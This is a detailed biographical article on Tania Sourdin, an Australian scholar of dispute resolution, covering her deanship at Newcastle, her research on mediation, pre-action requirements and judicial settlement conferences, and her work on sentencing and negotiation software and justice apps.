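# Tania Sourdin, Australian scholar of dispute resolution and former Newcastle law dean

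## Who is Tania Sourdin, and what posts has she held?

Tania Sourdin is an Australian lawyer and researcher who studies how people settle disputes, in and out of court. She was dean of the law school at the University of Newcastle, north of Sydney, from 2016 to 2023. Before that she directed a research centre on court reform at Monash University in Melbourne. She wrote the textbook *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, which reached its sixth edition in 2020. Alternative dispute resolution (ADR) refers to ways of settling a dispute without a court judgment, such as negotiation, mediation and conciliation. Since 2018 she has also published books, chapters and articles on whether a machine could or should do a judge's work, including "Must a Judge be Human?".

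"I started off as a lawyer before becoming more of an empirical researcher," Sourdin told the University of Newcastle for a profile while she was dean. Her empirical research largely examines how long cases take, what they cost and how people experience them. She also defines the justice system broadly, to include everything from a first complaint to a formal court decision. This helps explain the range of her career, which has included a law reform agency, tribunals, a broadband network and a plan to change how a whole city handles conflict.

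### Mediation, adjudication, courts and tribunals

A dispute can end because one side drops it, because the two sides agree, or because somebody else decides. The barrister Chris Patterson put this division to Sourdin in an interview, the Law Down Under Podcast's *Justice and Legal Apps*. She accepted it, but added that some people who drop a case simply give up because it costs too much or takes too long. By her figure, only about one and a half percent of civil cases in the Supreme Courts of New South Wales and Victoria get as far as a hearing. (Software produced the transcript of that interview and ChatGPT corrected it, so its finer details call for some caution.)

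In a mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach their own agreement. The mediator can ask questions, carry offers between the parties and press each side on the weaknesses in its case, but cannot impose a result if they don't agree. Conciliation is similar, except that a conciliator will often suggest terms. In adjudication, each side presents its evidence and arguments, and a judge or tribunal member works out what happened, applies the law and makes a decision that binds both sides. Mediation and adjudication overlap a good deal in practice, because Australian courts can order parties to try mediation before a trial, even when one of them objects.

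Courts and tribunals both decide cases, but judges hold office until a fixed retirement age and generally work under formal rules of evidence, while tribunal members usually serve fixed terms and some are not lawyers. Statutes create tribunals for particular kinds of case, and their hearings are meant to be cheaper and less formal than a court's. The Constitution reserves federal judicial power for courts, so federal tribunals deal mostly with government decisions. If an official refuses someone a pension, the tribunal reconsiders the facts and can replace the official's decision with the one it finds correct or preferable. A court reviewing the same refusal normally checks only whether it was lawful. State tribunals are less restricted and also settle private disputes, such as a tenant's claim for the return of a rental bond.

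### Practice, law reform and tribunals

Sourdin took degrees in arts and law at the University of New South Wales, then a master of laws and a PhD at the University of Technology Sydney, according to her University of Newcastle staff page, *Professor Tania Sourdin*. Patterson, introducing her on his podcast, said the two later degrees were from the University of Sydney, but the staff page is the better authority. He may have confused the two universities because Sourdin has been a visiting professor at Sydney.

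For most of her academic career, Sourdin has handled disputes as well as written about them. *Professor Tania Sourdin*, a biography from 2021 or later by the Judicial College of Victoria, which trains the state's judges, credits her with more than 30 years as a lawyer. That puts her start at around 1990 or a little before. It also credits her with 25 years in part-time tribunal posts and as a mediator.

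In the late 1990s she worked as a legal expert for the Australian Law Reform Commission, a federal agency that reviews areas of law at the Attorney-General's request and recommends changes. The Commission was then examining the federal civil justice system, including how cases ran in the courts and tribunals and whether leaving each side's lawyers in control made them slow and expensive. The inquiry ended in 2000 with the report *Managing Justice*. Sourdin told Patterson that she helped write issues papers, which set out the Commission's questions and invite answers before it decides on recommendations. Her contribution included work on technology.

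Sourdin then held senior academic posts at the University of Western Sydney, La Trobe University in Melbourne and the University of Queensland. She also taught judges court craft, civil procedure, decision making and how to deal with complex behaviour in the courtroom, and took part in orientation programmes for newly appointed judges.

Patterson said Sourdin had held part-time senior appointments for over 20 years at two tribunals, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and the Consumer, Trader and Tenancy Tribunal. The first was the main federal body for reviewing government decisions until a successor replaced it in 2024. The second was a New South Wales body that heard disputes between customers and traders or tenants and landlords until the state merged it into a larger tribunal at the start of 2014. BenchTV's *Head of School and Dean of Law*, a speaker's biography from a provider of legal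 education videos, adds that she sat as a senior member on appeals. Only Patterson's introduction names the tribunals, but the length of service is consistent with what the Judicial College gives.

This experience matters for Sourdin's later writing about machines that judge, because she had decided cases for years, which many legal academics who write about adjudication have never done. In the consumer and tenancy tribunal, the sums are often small and many people appear without a lawyer.

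### Adviser to the broadband industry

Her best-documented advisory role involves NBN Co, the government-owned company that runs Australia's National Broadband Network. NBN Co sells wholesale access to the internet companies that serve households, and in most places a retailer that dislikes the terms has no comparable network to turn to. To reassure the competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), NBN Co gave a formal undertaking about how it would treat its customers. The undertaking included a procedure for disputes over its standard access agreements, which applied until 30 June 2019.

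Under that procedure, NBN Co nominated people and the regulator, the ACCC, approved them. According to the ACCC's *Dispute resolution arrangements* (2014), it approved Sourdin as "resolution advisor" on 3 April 2014, and she provided her services through a company called Endispute Pty Ltd. A month later it approved a pool of 23 people who could serve on arbitration panels, ten of them senior or Queen's counsel. The panels heard disputes and had to follow guidelines approved by the ACCC, while the advisor's role was to help run the scheme. When the ACCC settled the guidelines in October 2014, it insisted on changes, one of which dealt with reports the advisor would have to give it on request.

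That change mattered because NBN Co had nominated the adviser and would itself be a party to every dispute under the scheme, so retailers had an obvious reason to question her independence. Regulatory approval and reporting to the ACCC partly addressed that concern. Anyone who designs a private dispute scheme faces this difficulty, and Sourdin was by then a specialist in such design, with consulting work overseas as well.

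Her first term ran to 16 April 2016. The ACCC then approved a reappointment to the end of October, and NBN Co used an option to extend it by a year, to 31 October 2017. She seems to have stayed on after that, since the Judicial College biography still lists the role as current and held since 2014.

### The Monash centre

The Australian Centre for Justice Innovation, which Sourdin directed at Monash University, began in 2011. Monash's record of the grant behind it uses a longer name, *Australian Centre for Court and Justice System Innovation*. Victoria's justice department provided A$400,000 for work from January 2011 to December 2014. The record also names the New South Wales justice department as a funder but gives no amount. Arie Freiberg, a sentencing scholar who was then Monash's dean of law, was the primary chief investigator, and Sourdin was chief investigator.

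The Victorian money comes to A$100,000 a year over four years. That might pay for one researcher, so larger studies would have needed separate funding. State governments run most of Australia's courts, and two of them were supporting research into how well the justice system worked. Such backing can give a researcher access to court files and staff that outsiders find hard to reach, but it also means that the governments supporting the research have a stake in its findings.

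Monash University's *Australian Centre for Justice Innovation* gives the centre's purpose as supplying "an evidence base for effective improvements to law and justice systems" and making those systems easier to use. The centre also trained students in research. In a March 2013 interview with a New York organisation that works on court reform, published as the Center for Justice Innovation's *Innovation Down Under* (2013), Sourdin explained how her centre supported reform through research and experimental projects. The premise was that a court should try out a new procedure and measure the result before reorganising around it. Hospitals had long tested new treatments this way, but courts mostly had not, and their statistics were often too poor for the purpose. Sourdin told Patterson that courts sometimes do not know how their cases end.

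Patterson's introduction must be wrong that Sourdin left Monash in 2011. The Australian Centre for Justice Innovation says it was founded that year, she spoke as its director in 2013, and Newcastle welcomed her as a new arrival from Monash in 2016.

### Dean at Newcastle

The University of Newcastle's *Law School welcomes Professor Tania Sourdin*, published on 6 July 2016, describes her as the foundation (first) chair and director of the Monash centre. At Newcastle she became dean and head of the law school. She later said the school had about 1,200 students and guessed that 60 to 65 percent of them came from the city or the surrounding region.

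Newcastle already had a reputation for practical teaching, which Sourdin built on. Students there work with real clients under the supervision of qualified lawyers, at a legal centre in the city and at outreach clinics, including one called Law on the Beach. The Law Society of New South Wales (2022), the professional body for the state's solicitors, named Sourdin Legal Academic of the Year. It credited her with thoroughly reforming the curriculum to give every student skills in problem solving and professional communication, bringing Indigenous knowledge into the degree, and extending the clinics, which by then gave free legal advice to roughly 5,000 people a year.

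She also introduced an early-entry scheme for Indigenous applicants and led the development of another for refugees. In its award citation, the Law Society attributes the school's 6.5 percent share of Indigenous students to the first scheme. It gives no earlier figure, so the size of the scheme's effect remains unclear, and award citations are written to praise the recipient. The other two finalists that year were Laurie Berg of the University of Technology Sydney and Tony Song of the University of New South Wales.

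Her grants at Newcastle included one in 2019 for work on national standards for law schools, which cover what a school owes its students in areas such as teaching and resources. The project was closely related to her work as dean. She also continued her research on judging and ran a network of people who study judges and new technology. The network was part of the Law and Society Association, an international scholarly body based in the United States. Its membership appears to have grown, since the University of Newcastle's profile of her gives it as about 40 in one passage and about 80 in another, and she spoke on the podcast of some 120 scholars around the world.

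### The restorative city

The most ambitious project she attempted at Newcastle extended well beyond the university and involved the idea of a restorative city, where institutions try to deal with harm by bringing together the people involved rather than turning first to punishment or exclusion. The idea grew out of criminal justice. In a typical restorative conference, an offender who has admitted an offence meets the victim, often with family or supporters present, and a trained facilitator runs the meeting. They discuss what happened and whom it hurt, then try to agree on what the offender should do to repair the harm. The process is somewhat like mediation, but it doesn't treat the two sides as equals with competing claims, because one has accepted responsibility for a wrong.

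In the University of Newcastle's *Transforming Newcastle into a restorative city* (2018), Sourdin proposed using these methods in schools, social services, policing and workplaces. A school using them might respond to a fight by sitting the pupils down together before considering suspension. The law school had local reasons to try this, as the University of Newcastle's *Newcastle as a restorative city* refers to pockets of disadvantage in employment, income, education, housing, child welfare and criminal justice.

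The project opened with a two-day symposium on 14 and 15 June 2018. The keynote speakers included Mark Speakman, then the state's attorney general; Jennifer Llewellyn, a law professor at Dalhousie University in Canada; Gale Burford, an emeritus professor of social work at the University of Vermont; and Paul Nixon, New Zealand's chief social worker. John Braithwaite, the Australian criminologist whose work did much to establish restorative justice as a field, also spoke. The Ian Potter Foundation, the Red Cross and NED Inc., a charity that sponsors restorative projects, supported the event. The evening before the symposium, Wayne Martin, the chief justice of Western Australia, gave the law school's annual public lecture on what the justice system could contribute. The *Newcastle Law Review* later published it as *Restorative Cities* (2018).

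Sourdin and her colleagues also presented the idea to a local audience at a forum of the Newcastle Institute. She appeared with two other academics from the university, a police commander from neighbouring Lake Macquarie, a children's court magistrate and the head of a victims' organisation. The panel was well chosen, because police and magistrates decide whether a young offender goes to a conference or a hearing, and the process needs victims who are willing to take part.

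The project produced the symposium, a growing network of community partners and some university-led projects, but its effect on the city is harder to judge. The University of Newcastle anticipated less offending and reoffending, better school results, more productive workplaces and eventually a "happier and safer city", without giving figures for crime or schooling in Newcastle. Sourdin argued for the plan by claiming that restorative justice had reduced offending and reoffending in criminal systems around the world. Even if that is true, it is evidence about meetings between offenders and victims. It is much weaker evidence that using the same approach across a city's schools and offices would bring the economic growth she also hoped for. The lack of a published before-and-after comparison is a real gap, especially since her research centre had emphasised measuring reforms.

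### After the deanship

Sourdin became President of Academic Senate in January 2023, according to the council list in the University of Newcastle's *The Hon. Patricia Forsythe AM*. A university's scholars oversee teaching and research standards through its academic senate. At Newcastle, the senate's president also sits on the University Council, the university's highest decision-making body. Sourdin was both president and law dean for part of 2023.

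Belinda Bennett, a health law specialist from Queensland University of Technology, succeeded Sourdin as dean. The University of Newcastle's *Professor Belinda Bennett* dates her arrival as head of school and dean to 2023, which establishes the year Sourdin's deanship ended but not the month. By then the school had become the School of Law and Justice. Bennett had also written on AI, publishing a 2020 article with Angela Daly on whether the law could, would or should grant rights to robots.

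Sourdin led the Senate until the end of 2024. Early that year she launched a newsletter, the University of Newcastle's *Senate Spotlight Issue 1* (2024), which introduced Senate members one at a time so that staff and students would know whom to approach with a problem. This fits her view that handling complaints is part of the justice system. The Australian Academy of Law's *Tania Sourdin* lists her as a fellow. The University of Newcastle made her an emeritus professor in late 2024. She has continued to publish, with work listed for 2025, and now focuses on the governance of AI.

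## What did her research on mediation and the courts find?

Sourdin's studies generally found that mediation and other early steps work well for the people who use them. They also found that some of the people who most need help never reach these steps. While she was dean, the University of Newcastle's *People* credited her with research in 11 courts and tribunals and in five dispute schemes outside the courts. Governments, courts and professional bodies paid for much of this work, and several of them had a stake in the findings.

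### The textbook

Sourdin's *Alternative Dispute Resolution* first appeared in 2002. The University of Newcastle's *Emeritus Professor Tania Sourdin* lists a new edition every three or four years after that, and the latest has about 900 pages. The book serves law students as well as practising lawyers and mediators. Tom Bathurst, then chief justice of New South Wales, said in 2011 that lawyers sent the wrong cases to ADR, or sent them at the wrong time, largely because most had never studied it in any depth.

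Dispute resolution processes are usually classified by what the neutral person does. Mediation is facilitative, conciliation is advisory, and arbitration is determinative because the arbitrator hears both sides and makes a decision. But Sourdin told the Parliament of Victoria Law Reform Committee's *Inquiry into alternative dispute resolution* (2007) that some organisations claim to mediate when their staff are actually carrying offers back and forth by telephone. This makes research harder because a study of "mediation" may cover several different processes.

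### Mediation in Victoria's higher courts

Victoria's courts began sending civil cases to mediation in large numbers in about 1992. A County Court judge later told the Parliament of Victoria (2007) that the court referred all its civil cases to mediation, perhaps with slight differences in commercial cases, and generally held the mediation about three months before trial. Nobody knew much about the results, because a court might record a case as settled without knowing whether a mediator had helped.

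Victoria's Department of Justice commissioned Sourdin to assess how the state's Supreme and County Courts used mediation and how effective it was. She sampled court files from the first three months of 2008. She also surveyed the mediators in all the court-referred mediations the study identified, according to Warren (2010), then the state's chief justice. The mediators mostly held private sessions with each side, which they said they used to discuss issues and explore options.

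Sourdin's report, *Mediation in the Supreme and County Courts of Victoria* (2009), found that mediation mostly met its objectives. Many parties and lawyers supported it and thought the outcomes benefited both sides. The report also estimated that parties saved significant sums, but this needs some caution because it depends on what a case would have cost without mediation. In a court that referred nearly every case, there was no similar group of unreferred cases for comparison.

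People who went to a hearing were often about as satisfied with the process as people who mediated. Sourdin reported this in *Five Reasons Why Judges Should Conduct Settlement Conferences* (2011), drawing on the Victorian study and an earlier one in New South Wales. Litigants disliked the expense and delay of hearings. Her evidence for mediation is therefore strongest on time and money, and weaker on the common claim that people find it fairer than a trial.

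Sourdin told the Parliament of Victoria Law Reform Committee's *Inquiry into vexatious litigants* (2008) that the sample contained fewer people without lawyers than she had expected, and that none of them had gone to mediation, even where a judge had ordered it. The reason was not clear from the files. She thought it quite likely that some had refused to pay for a private mediator, and most County Court lists had no free alternative. The other side may also have been unwilling to take part. Apart from these few, the people using the higher courts tended to be wealthy and well educated, and were often repeat litigants.

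She also found that legal mediators in these courts did no intake, the preliminary conversations in which a mediator learns who the parties are, what they need and whether mediation suits them. This may matter little in most commercial disputes, but it matters a good deal when one party is very distressed or has an impairment that affects decisions. Sourdin argued against automatically excluding such people from mediation. She suggested using two mediators, preparing more carefully and not assuming that a mediation will finish in an afternoon. Her report recommended better training, accreditation of mediators, earlier referral in suitable cases and more attention to people without lawyers or from regional Victoria.

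### A national standard for mediators

Sourdin had already helped create an accreditation system for mediators when she recommended accreditation. In September 2007 she wrote the project report for the National Mediator Accreditation System, which began on 1 January 2008 after about a decade of work in the field. The system was voluntary. To qualify, mediators generally had to take a five-day course and then show their skills in a simulated mediation, either on video or with a coach. Courts, tribunals and professional organisations could become accrediting bodies.

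Sourdin called the standard "fairly minimalist" and defended it on practical grounds. Australian mediators included commercial lawyers, health workers, community volunteers and even school pupils, so requiring a university qualification would have excluded many of them. She also wanted to avoid what had happened in the United States, where professions fought over who controlled mediation and, by one count she cited, some 500 accreditation systems had emerged. Her argument for starting low and raising the standard later is reasonable, but five days of training is little preparation for the difficult mediations she described to Parliament the following year.

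Sourdin later examined whether the national system made enough room for Indigenous practice. In 2022 the Mediator Standards Board gave her and Bin Li, a Newcastle colleague, A$29,000 to study how it might recognise First Nations approaches to peacebuilding and peacemaking. Accreditation favours people who have taken a recognised course, while a community may give more weight to an elder's standing and knowledge of the families involved. Helen Bishop and A. Boyle joined them as authors, and the team published a report and an article on the findings in 2024, then an article on methods for First Nations-led research in 2025.

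### Do compulsory early steps save money?

Sourdin changed her mind about whether mediation should be mandatory. In the 1990s she sat on committees that considered voluntary participation essential. By 2007 she described herself as a strong supporter of mandatory mediation, partly because research had found similar outcomes for mandatory and voluntary mediation, and partly because of her experience as a mediator. People ordered to attend often said their case could never settle, but after some hours it generally did. She still opposed sending every case to mediation without checks on quality, and she worried about family law services that left people without legal advice.

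Pre-action requirements, which vary widely, apply this kind of pressure before anyone starts a court case. Australia's Civil Dispute Resolution Act 2011 requires the parties in many federal cases to file a statement of the "genuine steps" they have taken to resolve the dispute. These might include writing to the other side, handing over relevant documents or considering mediation, but the Act doesn't require any particular step. Some other schemes require the parties to mediate.

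In *Exploring Civil Pre-Action Requirements*, Sourdin (2012) examined which pre-action requirements work and whether they are fair. The Monash centre, which the Victorian government was funding at the time, produced the report with the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration, a body that supports research on courts. The study combined case studies with qualitative and quantitative evidence. In *Civil Dispute Resolution Obligations*, Sourdin (2012) reported that some requirements had saved time and money, particularly where an organised scheme supported them. For example, a Northern Territory Supreme Court rule about exchanging material before a case begins appeared to have shortened most disputes. The requirements differed too much to judge as a group, and she found it difficult to assess whether the lighter federal model was fair.

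Critics replied that early steps can add to the cost of a dispute. Lawyers call this front-loading, because the parties pay at the start for work they might never have needed. Suppose an early meeting costs the two sides A$2,000 in total and a lawsuit would cost them A$40,000. Over 100 disputes, the meetings would cost A$200,000, so they would have to prevent five lawsuits to break even, or fewer if they also made the remaining cases cheaper. Most disputes settle anyway, so a high settlement rate after compulsory meetings does not prove that the meetings saved money.

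Much of the evidence came from England, which had introduced detailed pre-action protocols as part of wider court reforms. One study found that the cost of comparable cases had risen substantially since 2000, and that the reforms were one possible cause. Lord Justice Jackson's later review of litigation costs found that protocols written for particular kinds of dispute were useful, but that a general protocol covering all disputes often led people to waste money. *Implementation issues*, a chapter by the Australian Law Reform Commission, quotes a finding that most commercial lawyers, along with Commercial Court judges, thought the protocols added cost and delay "to no useful purpose at all".

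When the British government asked whether to make early steps mandatory, 61 percent of 211 respondents said yes. Every insurer that replied was in favour, as were most mediation providers, but only 42 percent of the 112 legal representatives were. Each group's interests help explain the split, since insurers pay legal costs and mediators gain work. Every judge was against, wanting courts to manage cases individually and order mediation only in suitable cases.

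Bathurst objected on grounds of fairness as well as cost. He argued that parties who mediate too early may not know how strong their case is, so they either fail to settle or settle for terms that don't reflect their legal rights. He also expected side disputes over whether parties had complied. However, Bathurst (2012) argued in *The Role of the Courts in the Changing Dispute Resolution Landscape* that ADR and the courts could complement each other. Sourdin noted that he had treated the federal Act as if it made mediation compulsory. She thought many of the other complaints were really about lawyers who behave badly or run up costs, and that clearer duties to act in good faith might reduce these problems.

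That answer deals better with bad conduct than with front-loaded costs, because a reasonable lawyer still charges for an early meeting. Jackson's distinction between specific and general protocols is more useful, and it fits Sourdin's finding that results depend on the scheme. Victoria repealed its requirement in 2011 after a change of government, and New South Wales postponed its version and then excluded the Supreme Court. In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts, has since backed a general protocol with compulsory ADR, according to Legal Futures' *CJC presses ahead with radical reform plans for pre-action protocols*. The council published that part of its review in August 2023, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Evolving pre-action protocols*.

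Sourdin, Margaret Castles and M. Muddle evaluated the protocols, a set of rules that South Australia's Supreme and District Courts had used since 2014. The Supreme Court paid for the first stage with a A$20,000 grant in 2015, and the Law Foundation of South Australia contributed A$36,364. The researchers reviewed earlier work, collected figures and opinions, and grouped their findings under cost, timeliness, fairness, effectiveness and people's attitudes. In their 2018 report, they supported keeping the protocols and strongly recommended adding mediation before a case starts.

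The state changed its rules in 2020, and the evaluation contributed to this reform, according to the University of Newcastle's *Improving Court Efficiency through Alternate Dispute Resolutions (ADR)*. Parties and their solicitors must now meet to try to settle or, failing that, to work out what evidence a trial will need. Judicial officers check that they have done so and can impose costs penalties if they haven't. This is less than the mediation the researchers wanted, but it does get people talking in person. The evaluation came before the new rules, so it can't show whether they saved money. In a follow-up article, Sourdin and Castles examined why lawyers hesitate to take part early, and found causes in the court system, professional habits and lawyers' preferences about timing.

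### Tax disputes and complaints

The Australian Taxation Office paid Sourdin A$120,000 to design and run a system for collecting feedback on ADR in its disputes with taxpayers. The work, done in 2013 and 2014, led to *Evaluating Alternative Dispute Resolution in Taxation Disputes* (2015), which she wrote with three colleagues. Such feedback can show whether taxpayers felt heard or thought the process took too long, but it is much less useful for judging whether they paid the right amount of tax.

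The ATO was also a party to the disputes it was paying her to evaluate. In December 2013 it set up a working group on preventing and resolving disputes early, and named her as a member alongside the Federal Court and the main tax associations. She was therefore advising the ATO on its approach while collecting views about it. This is a reason to give more weight to taxpayers' own answers than to any overall verdict on the ATO, though it doesn't make the evaluation wrong.

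Her complaint-handling research had a similar difficulty, because its funder's members had an obvious interest in a favourable finding. Sourdin worked with specialists in marketing and economics, including Jamie Carlson and Martin Watts, to find out whether handling complaints well brings in more money than it costs. SOCAP Australia, a society for professional complaint handlers, provided A$36,825 for a project that began in 2016 and A$41,818 for another in 2018 on public organisations.

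Return on investment is normally the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. If a company spends A$100,000 handling complaints and earns an extra A$150,000 as a result, its return is 50 percent. Costs include staff, systems and compensation. Benefits are harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how many customers would have left, how much they would have spent and how much damage their bad reviews would have done. A public agency can't count repeat sales, so it needs another measure, such as staff time saved when fewer complaints escalate.

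In 2018 the project produced a report, *Return on Investment of Effective Complaints Management*. The team published a summary of a review of the research in 2020. Earlier studies had linked good complaint handling with satisfied and loyal customers, but few had measured profitability. Organisations did not record all the costs and benefits, and researchers disagreed about what to count. Costs are easier to see than benefits, so managers often treat a complaints department as a drain on the budget. The review therefore gave SOCAP's members a plausible argument for more funding, but no dependable figure for the return.

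### Should judges help parties settle?

Sourdin argued in a 2011 article that judges should run settlement conferences. In the conferences she proposed, a judge trained in negotiation chairs a meeting with the parties, their lawyers or both. They discuss the issues, consider options and try to reach agreement or plan the rest of the case. The judge may offer some advice but does not meet either side separately. In a 2014 article, she again supported such conferences but opposed mediations in which a judge sees each party alone.

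Sourdin argued partly that conferences with a judge could improve access, because they spare the parties a private mediator's fee. This could help the people without lawyers who had dropped out of the Victorian system. Litigants can also speak more freely in a conference than at trial. She argued that a strict division between negotiation and litigation makes little sense, because judges have suitable skills and already influence settlement by managing cases. No Australian research had yet tested these conferences, and she relied on studies from Canada and New Zealand suggesting that they help to settle or narrow disputes.

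Her rule against private meetings addresses an old objection from Sir Laurence Street, a former chief justice of New South Wales who became a leading mediator. He argued that a judge who hears one side in private damages public confidence in the courts. The other side cannot know what the judge heard or reply to it. The Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Should judges mediate?* (2019) also describes a man who complained that he never got to speak face to face with the other party, his late son's partner, in a court mediation. A joint meeting would have allowed him to do so.

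Pressure on the parties is a harder problem. A judge who calls an offer sensible may have seen only part of the evidence, and a party may fear that refusing will count against them later. Meeting in the open does not remove that fear. Keeping the judge away from any later trial would help, but Sourdin's definition did not settle whether judges should withdraw, because some withdrew automatically and others continued if the parties agreed. Lawyers Weekly's *Judging mediation* points out that withdrawal leaves the court with one fewer judge available for the trial. A fixed rule of withdrawal would still make her proposal safer, at least where the parties have discussed offers in front of the judge.

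Victorian courts went further than she recommended. The Supreme Court of Victoria's *Judicial Mediation Model* (2018) sets out how the court assigns judicial officers to conduct mediations, taking account of a case's complexity and history. The County Court now has its own judicial dispute resolution programme, which Judge Sharon Burchell assessed in the Australasian Dispute Resolution Journal (2026).

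### The judge's other work

Sourdin developed this wider view of the job in two books she edited with Archie Zariski, a Canadian legal scholar. *The Multi-tasking Judge* (2013) compares the roles judges play in resolving disputes in different countries. Besides deciding a case, a judge may control its timetable, narrow the issues, chair settlement talks and, in some countries, mediate.

Sourdin and the psychologists Carly Schrever and Carol Hulbert studied the stress of judicial work. They surveyed 152 judges and magistrates from five Australian courts and reported in 2022 that magistrates, who sit in the lower courts, were significantly more stressed than judges. Stress was also higher among those who felt less autonomous, less competent or less connected to other people. The survey can't establish whether stress causes these feelings or results from them, but the findings are a reason not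 to add to judges' duties without giving them more time or support.

*The Responsive Judge* (2018) is about responsive judging, which means attending to the people and circumstances in a case as well as to its legal outcome. If a tenant without a lawyer misunderstands a question, for example, a responsive judge explains it again and makes sure the tenant can answer before deciding who is right. Sourdin had already distinguished this from seeking popularity, since a judge can listen carefully and still rule against the person speaking. In one chapter, she and the legal scholar Richard Cornes asked whether a judge needs to be human to be responsive.

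## How did court technology and AI enter her research?

Sourdin's work on court technology goes back to the late 1990s, when she helped write the technology material for an Australian Law Reform Commission inquiry while working there. She described herself to the Law Down Under Podcast as "a pretty early tech adopter". The commission's *Review of the Federal Civil Justice System (IPs 20-25)* (1998) lists six issues papers, including *Technology – What it Means for Federal Dispute Resolution*.

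### Software for sentencing and negotiation

She later helped build such tools in two projects with John Zeleznikow, an Australian specialist in AI and law. The Australian Research Council, which funds university research, paid for both. The University of Newcastle lists A$69,350 for legal decision support from 2003 to 2008 and A$312,825 for negotiation support from 2008 to 2011. On the podcast, Sourdin dated the second grant to 2007, perhaps because it was awarded before the work began. Some biographies call her "Chief Investigator", but the university's list calls her "Investigator" and names only Zeleznikow in the project team. The Council uses "Chief Investigator" for each of the main researchers on a grant, so the title would not mean that she led either project.

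The first project dealt with discretionary decisions, in which the law sets out the factors to consider but not how much weight to give each one. Two magistrates, for example, may lawfully give different weight to a burglar's remorse. Victoria also had no sentencing grid like Minnesota's, which is a table that gives a penalty range for each combination of offence and criminal record.

*Supporting Discretionary Decision Making with Information Technology* (Hall, Calabro et al., 2005), whose co-authors included Sourdin and Zeleznikow, modelled sentencing in Victoria's Magistrates' Court. The team gathered knowledge from experts, set it out as a model on paper and turned that into an online prototype. The model combined fixed rules, such as the two-year limit on the prison term a Victorian magistrate can impose for a single offence, with factors that call for judgment, such as whether an offender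 is truly sorry.

*Toulmin-based computational modelling of judicial discretion in sentencing* (2005) describes a closely related model based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's way of breaking down an argument. In its simplest form, an argument has a claim, facts and a reason the facts support the claim. If a man breaks into a house while a family is asleep, the claim might be that this is a serious burglary, the fact is that people were at home, and the reason is that breaking in put them in danger. That claim can then serve as a fact in the next argument, about whether he should go to prison. Linking arguments like this produces a tree with the sentence at the top, and a magistrate can disagree with one step without rejecting the rest.

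Judges don't necessarily reason this way. In 2005 the High Court of Australia favoured an approach in which the judge considers all the relevant factors together and reaches a single value judgment, without adding or subtracting time for each one. Vincent, Sourdin and Zeleznikow discussed the role of intuition in *Criminal Sentencing, Intuition and Decision Support* (2007). If sentencing depends on intuition, a tree of factors is more convincing as a checklist or a teaching aid than as a way to calculate a sentence.

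Negotiation support software starts from what the parties want. Zeleznikow and Emilia Bellucci had already built Family_Winner, a program in which a separating couple rated each item in dispute. It gave an item to whoever valued it more, then adjusted the remaining ratings to compensate the other person.

In a simplified version, Alex and Sam each spread 100 points over their property. Alex gives the house 60, the retirement savings 25 and the car 15. Sam gives the house 40, the savings 45 and the car 15. If Alex takes the house and Sam takes everything else, each gets 60 points' worth, so both should prefer this to splitting every item evenly.

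The result can still be unfair. If the house is worth A$800,000 and the rest A$300,000, Sam gets 27 percent of the total value, and a court might have awarded him or her much more. The second project's title refers to negotiation systems that comply "with notions of equity", and equity is the difficulty here. One solution is for a mediator to estimate the share each person would get in court, then use their preferences to decide who takes which items.

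Sourdin now describes the two systems she helped build as expert systems. People write the reasoning into an expert system, whereas a machine learning system finds patterns in past examples. Her next project gave her reasons to doubt that court judgments are good examples for such a system to learn from.

### Which cases reach a judge?

In 2015 the Australasian Institute of Judicial Administration gave Sourdin A$25,000 to study litigated cases using AI. She and a team built a web crawler, a program that gathers text from web pages, and looked for the characteristics of cases that end in a hearing. An article followed in the *Rutgers Computer and Technology Law Journal* in 2018.

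Sourdin told the podcast that most of these cases turned out to be unusual because of high behavioural or task complexity. Behavioural complexity might mean a litigant who distrusts everyone involved and rejects every offer. A building dispute with hundreds of alleged defects and conflicting expert reports would have high task complexity.

This is a problem for anyone training a model on judgments to predict outcomes or suggest settlements. By Sourdin's figure, about 15 of every 1,000 civil cases reach a hearing, so the model would learn from those 15 but be used to advise people whose disputes are more like the other 985. Collecting more judgments would not help much, since they would come from the same small group. Sourdin also warned that the data vary widely and contain inaccuracies.

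However, the difference between the two groups is hard to measure, because a crawler can collect judgments but settled cases usually leave no public account of what happened. Her warning would also matter less in a tribunal that decides large numbers of routine claims.

### Three levels of technology

Sourdin's three levels of technology date from 2015, and the University of Newcastle's *Justice Innovation* defines them. Supportive technology informs and advises people or helps them do their work, as when a judge and the lawyers hold a brief procedural hearing over Zoom. Replacement technology, such as a case management system that writes the court's letters, takes over tasks that people used to do. Disruptive technology, such as a program that decides a small claim without a judge, makes very different forms of justice possible.

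A technology's level depends on what it does in a particular court, so the same product can belong to more than one. Video is clearly supportive when it saves a lawyer a trip to a five-minute hearing, but it changes much more when a court uses it to hold a trial or pass a sentence. In 2021 Sourdin and three colleagues published "Death sentencing by Zoom", about a Singapore court that used a video link during the pandemic to sentence Punithan Genasan to death. They examined how the technology changed the experience of the people involved.

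Sourdin also took her views on technology to government inquiries. She says she gave evidence five times to the Productivity Commission, a federal advisory body, for its 2014 review of access to justice. The Commission noted that many courts had old systems that were hard to build on. Sourdin calls these systems inwardly focused because they serve registry staff more than litigants or lawyers. Victoria's own review cited her frequently in 2016, and the state government agreed that Victoria Legal Aid should keep exploring technology.

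### The Adieu app and the book on justice apps

Adieu is an Australian app for separating couples. Its maker, Adieu Technologies, paid A$29,545 for a 2019 project on which Sourdin was the only named researcher. She evaluated the app, and the work partly prompted her later book on justice apps.

A couple can do almost everything on a smartphone. Each person tells a chatbot what they own and owe, by typing or speaking, and the app uses the answers to fill in documents that a court could later need. It also sets a timetable. When a question needs human help, the app refers the couple to someone such as a mediator, a specialist in retirement savings or an adviser on parenting.

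Sourdin tried the app and was surprised at how well it worked. She had expected it to suit people under 40, but quite a few users were older. She thought lawyers could advise at the critical points in such a process, for example before a couple commits to an agreement, without handling the whole case.

These impressions are encouraging, but they don't show that couples reached fairer or more lasting settlements than they would have without the app. The maker's funding is another reason to want a comparison of outcomes with and without it. Some separating people are afraid of their partner or are hiding money, and an easy process could help the stronger party. Sourdin told the podcast that she would probably exclude many family cases from fully online treatment. The case for the app therefore depends on the referrals to people.

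*Digital Technology and Justice* (2020), which she wrote with Jacqueline Meredith and Bin Li, covers such apps more generally. Her framework for evaluating them looks at four things:

- ease of use
- effectiveness
- privacy and security
- interoperability, meaning how well an app exchanges information with other systems

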